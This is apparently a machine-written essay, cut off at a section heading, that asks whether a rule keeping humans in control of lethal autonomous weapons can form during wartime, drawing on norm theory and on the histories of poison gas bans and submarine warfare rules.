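# Can a rule against letting machines decide to kill form while wars are being fought?

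## What a weapons norm is and what this one would forbid

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Simple kinds are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a warship, entered service in 1980. Newer kinds use machine learning to recognize a wider range of targets in more crowded places. Armed forces also use target-selection software, which proposes people or places to attack, and a human approves or rejects each proposal.

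No treaty deals specifically with either technology. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In September 2026 an expert group there agreed on a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as heavily diluted, though a record number of states now want to negotiate binding rules. Many of these governments want a rule that keeps people in control of decisions to kill, and they are trying to write it while armies at war adopt the technology. Whether a rule can form under those conditions is partly a historical question, because states have tried to restrain other weapons before, especially poison gas and nuclear weapons. Comparing those attempts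 requires distinguishing between "norm", "ban" and "law", which people use loosely enough to hide important differences.

### Norms, taboos, treaties and custom

A weapons norm is a shared expectation that a weapon, or a way of using it, is wrong, whether or not a treaty prohibits it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which much later work builds on or disputes, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. It emphasizes "appropriate" because someone who breaks a norm meets disapproval as well as inconvenience. A taboo is a norm so strong that officials hardly consider using the weapon, and breaking it brings revulsion as well as practical disadvantages.

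A treaty rule binds the states that have joined the treaty, whatever their officials privately think of it, while customary law can bind states that have not signed a treaty. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, quotes the standard definition of custom from the statute of the International Court of Justice, "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". For a customary rule to exist, states must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or allows it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

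American landmines in South Korea show that a norm against a weapon can exist without a taboo or a clearly binding law. In 1997 more than a hundred governments took up a treaty against anti-personnel mines. The United States refused to join and kept its mines in Korea, so no treaty rule bound it. Custom did not clearly bind it either, since the treaty was new and several of the largest armies had stayed outside. There was no taboo, because American officials openly discussed and defended the mines. Yet Finnemore and Sikkink count the episode as evidence that a norm existed. American officials kept explaining why Korea was a special case, which they would not have needed to do if nobody objected to the mines.

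That inference is sound but limited. A justification shows that the speaker expects an audience to object, but the speaker may not share the objection. A government may justify a practice for decades without changing it.

Diplomats know these distinctions and exploit them. On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the Geneva group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate announced that the country would join the consensus. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the delegate added that joining created no new legal obligation and that Turkey was not acknowledging the text as settled customary law. Turkey thus supported the text on autonomous weapons without expressing the belief that it was legally binding, which could help turn it into custom.

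### Two accounts of how norms arise

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, people with strong convictions try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, for example, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm because others have, even where no movement at home demands it. They want to look legitimate and to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the third, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

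A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, and Finnemore and Sikkink say it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Their best-documented case is women's suffrage, which twenty states granted between 1848 and 1930 and some forty-eight more granted in the next twenty years. Tipping also depends on which states adopt the norm. Some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and for landmines these were the states that made or used mines. France and Britain, both producers, accepted the landmine norm in mid-1997, shortly before the cascade, which went ahead despite the American refusal.

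Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens when it does, and that many norms never reach that point. The one-third figure is a pattern drawn from a handful of cases. For a weapon whose leading makers are also fighting with it, which states adopt the norm probably matters more than how many do.

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, object that this account gives the decisive role to public argument. Armed forces design, test, train with and use a weapon long before diplomats discuss it. In doing so, they settle many small matters, such as how closely an object must match a profile before the system flags it, or how long an operator has to say no. Bode and Huelss call the resulting standards procedural norms, which define what works and what counts as the proper way of doing things inside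 an organization. They contrast these with fundamental norms, such as respect for human rights, which define what is morally right.

Bode and Huelss fear that procedural norms reshape fundamental ones. Through repeated use, an efficient practice becomes routine and then comes to look acceptable to people outside the armed forces, a process called normalization. In 2018 they had few autonomous weapons to study, so they argued largely from American drone strikes against suspected terrorists. In their view, the strikes never met the test for customary law, because too few states carried them out and the required legal conviction was missing. The strikes still created a status quo that critics found hard to challenge and that other states could exploit.

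Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm separately from behavior so that they can test whether the norm changes behavior. If practice itself makes the norm, however, any widespread habit might seem to qualify, and no evidence could count against the theory. The practice account therefore needs signs that soldiers and engineers regard a routine as the right way to work, not just a convenient one. Training manuals, design standards and doctrine can provide such signs, but much of this material is secret. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, reports that Bode's team works around the secrecy with manufacturers' brochures, comparisons with civilian technology and informal talks with officials.

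Military practice can also favor restraint, as Bode and Huelss concede. Armies depend on control, and many officers dislike handing attack decisions to software. The American armed forces cancelled several autonomy programs after spending heavily on them.

Landmines fit both accounts. In Ruigrok's report, Bode cites them as a weapon that armies used for decades before any convention dealt with it, which fits the practice account. But the campaign against landmines moved from emergence to cascade within a few years, so decades of routine use had not prevented a rule against them. Only a wider set of cases can settle whether wartime use prevents a later rule.

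### One attack, step by step

Suppose an air force wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. The work falls into five steps: find, identify, select, approve and strike. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) goes through the much longer procedure that NATO staffs follow and shows what machines already do in it.

Analysts must first search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for anything that might be a radar. There is far more of this material than people can examine, and machines already do much of the searching. Project Maven, a Pentagon program, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images.

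Next, someone must determine whether the object is a working radar and, if so, which type. Software can compare its shape or emissions with a library of those of known radars. Sari notes that judging whether a human source is credible is much harder to automate, although programs can check one source against another.

The staff then choose the radars that matter most to the commander's plan and that the available aircraft can reach, and move them to a shorter list. Some armed forces reportedly use AI to rank the candidates.

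To approve a target, reviewers check that it is a lawful military objective, that the rules of engagement allow the attack, and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A machine can reduce this review without eliminating it. Bode and Huelss cite five levels of human control proposed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting the attack. At a lower level, the person picks from a list that a program has drawn up. Near the lowest level, the program selects the target and the person has a limited time to veto it. Supervisors of such systems sometimes have as little as ten seconds, Bode told Ruigrok, which is hardly enough to verify anything independently.

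Last comes the strike. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

When a target turns up too late for the full procedure, staff apply the same tests faster and with less information. According to Sari, no existing system automates the whole sequence. Target-selection software works on the early steps and produces a recommendation, and a person makes at least one decision between the recommendation and the explosion.

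An autonomous weapon removes the human from the final steps of an attack. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radars. People choose the area and the category of target, and they launch it. The Harpy then searches for emissions, compares them with its library of hostile signatures and attacks a match, and no one confirms the choice. Finding, identifying and selecting a target therefore all happen a second time, on a small scale, after the last human decision. People still approve the attack, but they do so earlier, and their approval covers any radar of a certain type in a certain area, whereas a bomber crew would have had approval for one particular radar.

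That shift from an individual target to a category separates an autonomous weapon from an ordinary guided missile. The chair of the Geneva group made the same distinction in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's description covers a weapon if the attackers have set only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, but not if the attackers have themselves determined the specific targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

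The shift also raises a legal problem. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete this check before activating the weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object about to be hit, which nobody can identify at launch. If Sari is right, the machine does part of the verifying, and lawyers have to decide whether that is allowed. Under the ICRC's view, the commander would have to narrow the target category, the area and the time until anything that matches is certain to be a lawful target. That may be possible for a radar far from any town, but it is much harder for a pickup truck.

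### Why human control is mainly a rule on conduct

Governments have argued for a decade about which weapons the word "autonomous" covers. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) distinguishes a standard definition from a demanding one. The standard definition, which the Pentagon and the ICRC share in substance, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It includes missile interceptors and, as Lundgren and Wood read it, even landmines. Britain long preferred a demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This let the British government say it had no such weapons and planned none.

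The Geneva text follows the standard definition. A draft definition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention, and a weapon still meets it if a human has set the parameters of the target. Lundgren and Wood quote the 2026 wording, which describes a system capable of doing this "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that the phrase excludes very little, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill.

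A rule on an object bans a kind of weapon outright, as the treaties on poison gas do. A rule on conduct limits how a force may use a lawful weapon, and the classic example is the duty to protect a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that the rule now taking shape is a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. Almost any weapon can carry autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on a person. Bode and Huelss write that many existing weapons are arguably just a software update away from greater autonomy, so the same drone could comply with the rule one day and violate it the next.

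Meaningful human control means that a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough time and power to intervene, to be truly responsible for it. The phrase came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The draft put before the Geneva meeting in September 2026 made the idea somewhat more specific. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the draft's elements: oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on such things as the area, duration and number of attacks, assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission, and the ability to switch the weapon off. Nearly all of these concern what commanders and operators do, but some also depend on the weapon's design, since an operator can switch it off only if the manufacturer has made that possible.

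The adopted report still requires "control and human judgment", but governments do not agree on what that involves. In a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate calls human control important but says that each state should decide its forms and methods. An army could then define the duty for itself and would seldom violate it. Turkey holds that control need not be direct or constant.

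Parts of the proposed rule come closer to banning an object. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that a person's presence would trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would also limit conduct by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because other targets change status. A civilian bus that is carrying soldiers, for example, may no longer be a military target by the time the weapon reaches it.

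The distinction between banning an object and restricting conduct affects how well a rule can survive a war. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist James Fearon's formula for a norm, "good people do not do X in situations A, B and C." A rule on conduct consists largely of such situations, which a ban on an object hardly needs, and in war people can argue about whether each one applied. A rule's survival also depends on whether violations are visible. Soldiers who have breathed gas know that the enemy used it, and the survivors of a ship that a submarine sank without warning can say so. When a drone kills someone, the body and the wreckage may not show whether an operator confirmed the target, and any proof would be in the attacker's own records.

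### Agreed, obeyed, restored

The question of whether a rule against letting machines decide to kill can form in wartime is three separate questions: can states agree on the rule during a war, will armies obey it in combat, and can anything restore it if they break it? A rule against a weapon may do well on one of these and badly on another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Evidence of agreement is a text or public pledge dated during a war. A state at peace gives up little by renouncing a weapon, so the signatures that matter most are those of states at war and states that make the weapon. A weaker promise still counts, such as a no-first-use pledge not to use a weapon unless the enemy uses it first. But the terms have to be read together with any reservations, and a rule that forbids only what no army wanted to do is poor evidence that wartime agreement is possible.

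Obedience is the hardest to prove, because non-use alone does not show that a norm was at work. An army may leave a weapon alone because it has none, because the weapon works badly, or because the enemy would retaliate in kind. If an army keeps an operator in charge of every drone strike, it may be acting on principle, or its software may not yet be able to tell a tank from a tractor. The evidence for a norm is stronger if commanders still refuse to let the drone finish the attack alone when the software is good enough and the enemy is jamming the radio link. Good evidence of obedience therefore shows that the army had the weapon and that its officers saw an advantage in using it, and includes records from the time showing that they held back at least partly because they thought its use wrong or unlawful. Fear of retaliation will often appear in the same records, and then the historian has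 to judge how much each motive mattered.

A violation does not prove that the norm is dead. Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from behavior, and the violator's conduct afterwards can help show whether the norm survives. A government that hides the attack, denies it or pleads a special exception is still treating the norm as something its audience believes in. If it uses the weapon openly, offers no reasons and hears no protest, normalization is probably far along. But people debate neither routine practices nor weapons under a strong taboo, so silence is informative only once it is clear whether armies are using the weapon.

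A rule has been restored only if it was broken and armies later returned to it. The end of the fighting is not enough to show this, because armies then stop using most of their weapons anyway. Stronger evidence would be that a violator gives up the weapon under pressure, or that other armies could copy the violator but choose not to. The strongest evidence comes from a later war in which belligerents have the weapon and a reason to use it, but do not. The record also has to show why armies returned to the rule, because diplomats who want to repair a rule would draw different lessons from a case in which inspectors brought about the return than from one in which the threat of retaliation did.

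## Poison gas from 1899 to 1945: banned, used on a vast scale, banned again

Governments first renounced gas weapons in 1899, before any army had them. Germany broke that promise in 1915, its enemies followed within months, and by 1918 gas was an ordinary part of artillery fire. A second ban in 1925 left wide gaps, and Italy and Japan used gas in the 1930s. The armies that fought each other in Europe from 1939 to 1945 held large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle. Historians disagree over how much of that restraint was due to the ban.

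### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The first ban came out of a peace conference in The Hague. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the signatories agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The ban covered only wars between signatories, and it stopped applying as soon as a non-signatory joined either side.

They gave up little by making this promise, since no such projectile existed. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states will give up a weapon they want. But it later helped diplomats who wanted a new ban, because they could present the new one as confirming the old.

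The Hague conferences also repeated an older prohibition on poison and poisoned weapons, but few lawyers of the time read it as covering gas. Miloš Vec, a legal historian, went through their textbooks for Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017) and found them writing about poisoned wells, food and rivers. Frantz Despagnet, a professor in Bordeaux, was one of the few who considered poisoned air. When war came in 1914, neither this prohibition nor the rule on gas shells clearly covered a cloud of gas drifting on the wind.

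### Ypres and the German defence

Both sides tried irritants in the first months of the war, with little effect. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, French troops fired tear-gas rifle grenades from August 1914, and the Germans fired irritant shells at the British in October and at the Russians in January 1915. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it into the enemy's trenches.

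On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front. The cloud crossed the Allied trenches within minutes, and men without masks fled or suffocated. The publisher's description of *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* gives a toll of at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. The Germans took some fifty guns and a good deal of ground, but they had too few reserves nearby to break through. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had seen the attack mainly as a diversion to hide troop movements to the east.

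Germany's defenders offered several arguments, which were not entirely consistent. Some relied on the declaration's wording, saying that a cylinder is not a projectile and that a shell that also scatters steel fragments does not have spreading gas as its "sole object". Others argued that chlorine was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with howitzers, which was an objection to the rule itself. Haber told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that Falkenhayn had personally reviewed the law and was sure he had not violated it.

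Germany's official position was that France had used gas first. The *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, which the German press carried on 25 June 1915, reprinted a French War Ministry instruction from February on the use of gas grenades and cartridges. The instruction said the vapours irritated the eyes, nose and throat but were not deadly, at least in small quantities. The Germans took the last phrase as an admission that large quantities would kill.

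Vec notes that modern scholars reject this plea and find that Germany wanted to use gas for its own reasons. By making the plea, Germany also conceded, without intending to, that there was a law to break, since a reprisal is an act that would be unlawful if the enemy had not broken the law first. The norm had survived by the test that Finnemore and Sikkink's work suggests, because Germany felt obliged to plead an exception. But it was weak, because other Germans were arguing at the same time that it made no sense.

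Germany's enemies did little to defend the ban. Britain's commander in France, Sir John French, denounced the attack in a battle report as a breach of Germany's commitments at The Hague, and Lord Kitchener, the war minister, condemned it in the House of Lords. Vec found no official French protest, and the French mostly discussed how soon their factories could catch up. Governments complained far more loudly about the invasion of neutral Belgium.

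### How retaliation made gas routine

The British cabinet met several times before it approved retaliation. On 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, British troops released chlorine. The air was almost still, and in places the gas hung over the British trenches. In the first three days it caused 2,639 British casualties, seven of them fatal.

After that, each side looked for gases that the other's masks could not stop. The Germans introduced phosgene, which attacks the lungs, at Ypres in December 1915, and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas can stay on the ground for days, and it burns the skin through clothing, so a mask alone does not protect the wearer. Armies also switched from cylinders to shells, which depended less on the wind and could be fired by ordinary gunners. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of German artillery ammunition, 35 percent of French, a quarter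 of British and a fifth of American.

1914-1918-online counts 496,000 killed and wounded by gas in the four armies with usable records: 186,000 British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American. It describes even these figures as unreliable. Counts that include Russia and the other main belligerents reach about 1.3 million. Deaths are usually estimated at around 90,000, but more than half of that total is a disputed figure for Russia. Gas injured far more soldiers than it killed. British casualty clearing stations admitted 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, and 1,859 of the patients died, just over 1%. Supporters of gas later cited such ratios to call it the humane weapon.

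In the one notable attempt to stop the use of gas, the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring powers on 6 February 1918 to give it up. The ICRC warned of further escalation and proposed a treaty to return to the Hague rule. The Allies replied that they were using gas in reprisal, much as Germany had claimed in 1915. Both sides thus recognized the rule but kept using gas.

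Within seven years of the armistice, most of the major belligerents had signed a new ban on gas, although all of them had planned to use more of it in 1919. Their armies had special gas troops, drills and firing plans. Haber's institute in Berlin employed 150 scientists on gas, and the British testing ground at Porton Down covered more than 6,000 acres. The new ban counts against the idea that repeated use makes a weapon normal, which Bode and Huelss fear will happen with autonomous weapons.

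### How diplomats rebuilt the ban

The victors began by disarming the losers. Articles 171 and 172 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, import or possess poison gas, and required it to disclose how it had made its wartime gases. The victors accepted no such limits themselves, but the treaty described gas as already illegal, which gave diplomats one more precedent.

Military officers had little desire for a general ban. In 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations' military advisers for their opinion on gas. They replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than certain other methods if armies used it only against combatants, and that nobody could stop laboratories from studying it (Zanders, 2025, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). A committee of experts at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 largely agreed, and recommended only that states spare cities from gas, as they might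 from high explosives.

The American delegation overruled the experts. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a complete ban on gas in war, and the other four naval powers agreed. According to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates consented because they thought the article merely repeated the Hague declaration and Versailles, and they knew it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. Hughes would have settled for less if the others had resisted. The American Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, according to the notes to *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*, an online collection's page on the later agreement. But the treaty failed because it also restricted submarines and France refused to ratify it.

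Public fear kept attention on poison gas, and part of that fear came from people who wanted more gas. Price and Tannenwald describe how chemical companies and gas warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. The companies wanted protective tariffs, and the departments wanted to save their budgets. Opponents of gas told the same frightening stories to support a ban, and at first nobody contradicted either group.

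The lasting text emerged from a conference that governments held in Geneva in May 1925 to regulate the arms trade. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting war gases. According to Zanders, the proposal quickly ran into trouble in the committees. Many of the chemicals had civilian uses. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be helpless against neighbours who could make their own gas. The lawyers disagreed about whether international law already prohibited the use of gas. General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a promise by all states not to use gas, and most delegates came to share this view.

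The military committee wanted to leave that promise to a later conference. A Swiss delegate pressed for faster action, and Burton suggested that the forty or so governments present adopt the gas article from the failed Washington treaty. Poland persuaded the conference to add bacteriological weapons. The delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June, and it took effect in 1928.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol was short and left large gaps. States could still develop, make and store gas, and nobody had the power to inspect them. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders explains this as a contract. A state owed nothing to those outside the agreement, such as a colony or a rebel army, and if one party used gas against another, the victim could use it in return.

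Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. The Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930 attached the same two conditions, according to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*. The Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) concludes that these reservations and the contractual form turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

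The United States had proposed the text but did not join the treaty until 1975. In the Senate debate, David Reed of Pennsylvania complained that the treaty would force Americans to shoot, stab or blow up people they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm. He was thinking of wars against "the next savage race", a phrase that points to a limit in the norm that soon became important.

### Ethiopia, China and the limits of "civilized" war

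Spain and France had already used gas in their colonial campaigns between 1921 and 1927, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The History of Chemical Warfare*. The Protocol was not yet in force, and its terms would not have protected colonial peoples anyway.

The Protocol did apply to the invasion of Ethiopia, since both countries had joined it by the time Italian aircraft began to drop and spray mustard gas in the winter of 1935–36. Italian officials replied that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilized nation. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, excluding oil. It added no penalty for the gas, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had annexed Ethiopia.

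Japan used gas in China from 1937 until 1945, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the first volume of a standard history by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty did not strictly apply. China appealed to the League, and in May 1938 its council recalled that international law condemned toxic gas and asked governments for information. In 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued, but the United States never did.

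Neither victim could retaliate with gas, and no outsider punished the attacker much for using it. This is strong evidence that the Protocol gave little protection to a country without gas of its own. But the attackers' excuses had changed since 1915. Price and Tannenwald point out that Italy, unlike Germany, did not try to defend gas as a humane weapon. Price adds, in an interview for BackStory's history broadcast *Rules of Engagement*, that states that used gas but would not admit it helped spread the idea that its use was aberrant.

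### Why gas stayed off the battlefields of Europe

When war broke out in 1939, most people expected gas. They remembered how the last war had ended, and the British government had issued some 30 million masks, with special ones for babies. Price and Tannenwald report a near consensus on three causes of the restraint that followed: mutual threats of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas that public opinion and the Protocol reinforced, and armed forces that were not ready for gas warfare. In *Collections* (2020), the historian behind the blog ACOUP recalls that schools used to teach that nations had become too moral for chemical weapons, an explanation specialists have long found too simple.

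Price's own work is a genealogy of the taboo, a history of how people came to regard gas as a category apart. It gives the stigma a larger role because Price thinks it lies behind the other two causes. Armies were unready partly because officers had never accepted gas as a standard weapon, and legal and moral objections had contributed to their reluctance. Fear of retaliation also needs explaining, because it did not stop Germany and Britain from bombing cities and sinking merchant ships. Something must have made retaliation with gas seem worse, or made the first use of gas seem a bigger step. Price attributes this to decades of treaties and speeches that had marked gas as the weapon civilized states do not use.

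A threat might have worked better against gas for the simpler reason that the first gas shell is an obvious breach. An air force can begin by bombing a dockyard and move by degrees to the houses around it, and each side can blame the other for the last step. A clear line like this one against gas can deter even people who feel no revulsion, though it owes some of its clarity to the treaties Price describes. They banned all use of gas, whereas the Washington experts had wanted to ban only its use against cities.

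Some leaders felt little moral revulsion at using gas. AirVectors' self-published *A History Of Chemical Warfare* recounts that in 1940 Churchill prepared to use gas against German troops if they landed in England. Since Germany had not used gas, this would have broken Britain's promise. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on German cities and called it absurd to bring morality into the question. They advised against it, mainly because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. The Nazi regime was murdering people with gas in its camps, so it is hard to believe that moral revulsion kept it from using gas against soldiers.

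Fear of retaliation fits the German case better, though the fear rested partly on a mistake. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. According to AirVectors, Germany was ahead, but both sides believed they were evenly matched.

Doubts about the military value of gas are also part of the explanation. Good masks had made most gases less effective by 1918, and an army that wants to advance quickly gains little by contaminating the ground ahead of it. But low value cannot be the whole explanation. Military staffs had planned to use more gas in 1919, and Price and Tannenwald note that military establishments judged it favourably on many later occasions. SIPRI's history identifies times when a belligerent in the Second World War had strong reasons to consider using it: Britain under threat of invasion in 1940, the Soviet Union during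 the German advance, and Germany when the Allies landed in Normandy.

The retaliation argument and Price's account both predict the use of gas in Ethiopia and China. The attackers' enemies could not reply in kind, and a stigma that covered only war between "civilized" states would not have protected either country. Separating the two explanations requires a war in which a belligerent had gas, expected to gain from using it and had little to fear, but still held back.

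The Pacific war comes closest to a case of restraint without fear of retaliation. American troops did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective. Japan had gas and was using it in China, so it could have retaliated against Chinese troops and civilians, although it could hardly have reached American cities. Price and Tannenwald therefore go a little too far in saying there was no threat of retaliation. The restraint is still difficult to explain by fear alone, particularly since the United States had not ratified the Protocol and was burning Japanese cities from the air.

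Price and Tannenwald also list later wars without gas, among them Korea and the French war in Algeria. These are weaker tests, because SIPRI's catalogue includes allegations of chemical warfare in several of them. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared gas with submarine attacks and city bombing, emphasizes instead the habits of military organizations, which may best explain why armies were so unready.

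On this evidence, fear of retaliation was probably the most important immediate reason Germany and the Allies held back from using gas against each other in the Second World War. The stigma worked more slowly, by keeping gas out of ordinary military planning between the wars, and its direct influence is clearest in the Pacific.

### Agreement, obedience and repair

The belligerents of the First World War did not agree on any rule about gas while they fought. The 1899 declaration preceded the war by fifteen years, the Red Cross appeal of 1918 produced no agreement, and governments signed the Geneva Protocol seven years after the fighting stopped. During the Second World War, belligerents that had gas reaffirmed a rule that diplomats had written in peacetime. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe the Protocol if the other side did. In June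 1943 Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first.

Armies obeyed the Hague ban for less than nine months of war. The Geneva ban held between the European armies, which could all retaliate with gas, but it failed to protect Ethiopians and Chinese.

Gas programs continued after the armistice, so peace alone did not restore the rule. American diplomats pushed for a new ban, frightened citizens supported it, and much of its wording came from older treaties. The reservations made the ban easier for governments to accept, because their armies could keep their gas. States did not agree on a worldwide treaty banning the stocks as well until 1993, so the Second World War began with both the rule and the means of retaliation in place. Nobody can say with confidence how well the rule would have held without the threat of retaliation.

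## Submarine attacks and city bombing: rules on conduct that gave way in war

Between 1939 and 1945, the European powers that did not use their poison gas sank merchant ships without warning and burned cities, although their governments had accepted limits on both practices before or just as the war began. These limits were rules on conduct, as a duty to keep a person in control of an armed drone would also be.

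### Why obeying the rule endangered a submarine

Naval custom protected merchant crews long before submarines existed. Under prize law, also called the cruiser rules, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before doing anything else. If the ship carried contraband, meaning goods useful to the enemy's war effort, the warship's captain could seize or sink it, but only after seeing to the crew's safety. 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016) lists the accepted ways to do this: taking the crew aboard, sending the ship to a friendly port under a few of the warship's own sailors, or putting the crew into lifeboats close to land.

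A large cruiser could do all of this, but a submarine had no room for prisoners and seldom had sailors to spare, and surfacing to make the search meant giving up its only real protection. Britain then made surfacing more dangerous. According to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*, the British put deck guns on merchant ships, sent out decoys with hidden guns, known as Q-ships, and flew neutral flags. These were sensible ways to protect shipping, but they also gave German captains a reason to fire without warning. Human control can similarly make a drone more vulnerable, since a remote operator usually needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

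### Germany backs down twice, 1915 to 1917

Germany announced its first campaign as an answer to the British blockade. The *German Admiralty Declaration, 4 February 1915* made the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February, German forces would destroy every enemy merchant ship there, "without it always being possible to avoid danger to the crews and passengers", and neutral ships would also be at risk. This was unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning or search. The American reply of 10 February, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability* (1915), restated the old law that a belligerent could only stop and search a neutral ship unless there was a proper blockade.

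On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. When the United States protested, Germany correctly replied that the ship had carried contraband. In August another submarine sank the *Arabic*, and the United States threatened to break off relations. Germany then forbade attacks on passenger liners and moved its main effort to the Mediterranean. It resumed the campaign in March 1916, and that month a torpedo injured Americans on the *Sussex*. After another American threat, Germany promised to spare passenger ships and to let merchant crews leave before sinking their vessels (De Santiago Ramos, *Sussex Pledge*, 2015).

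Germany thus accepted a limit in the middle of a war, and largely kept to it for nine months, because a powerful neutral country had threatened to join its enemies. Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German fleet, was so disgusted by the limit that he recalled all his submarines from attacking trade around Britain.

By the end of 1916 German naval leaders had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender before American troops could matter. This made the risk of war with the United States seem bearable. They resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917 with 105 submarines, and in April they sank about 860,000 tons. The United States declared war that month. Britain began to sail its merchant ships in escorted convoys, which were harder to find and much more dangerous to attack, and losses eventually fell. German submarines sank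 6,394 ships over the whole war, by 1914-1918-online's count, without forcing Britain to surrender.

### The London Protocol of 1936

Britain depended on imports and wanted to abolish submarines, but other navies refused. The naval powers settled for restating the old duty in the 1930 London treaty, and did so again in the London Protocol of 6 November 1936, when most of that treaty was about to expire. Submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. A warship could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

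The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists more than forty states that had joined by early 1939. Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed at once, Germany joined seventeen days later, and the Soviet Union followed in February 1937. Nepal, which is landlocked, also joined. The norm had passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states and had the support of the critical states, those with large submarine fleets. Britain's navy minister had already told Parliament that Germany had agreed never to resume unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935).

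Naval officers saw problems with the rule. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute observed that an ordinary submarine, unaided, could not provide a place of safety in the open sea. On a strict reading, the rule therefore barred submarines from sinking almost any merchant ship in mid-ocean. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, a young American officer, objected that the rule gave armed merchant ships the same protection as unarmed ones, although a single gun could sink a surfaced submarine. He predicted that navies would ignore the rule.

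### How the rule collapsed

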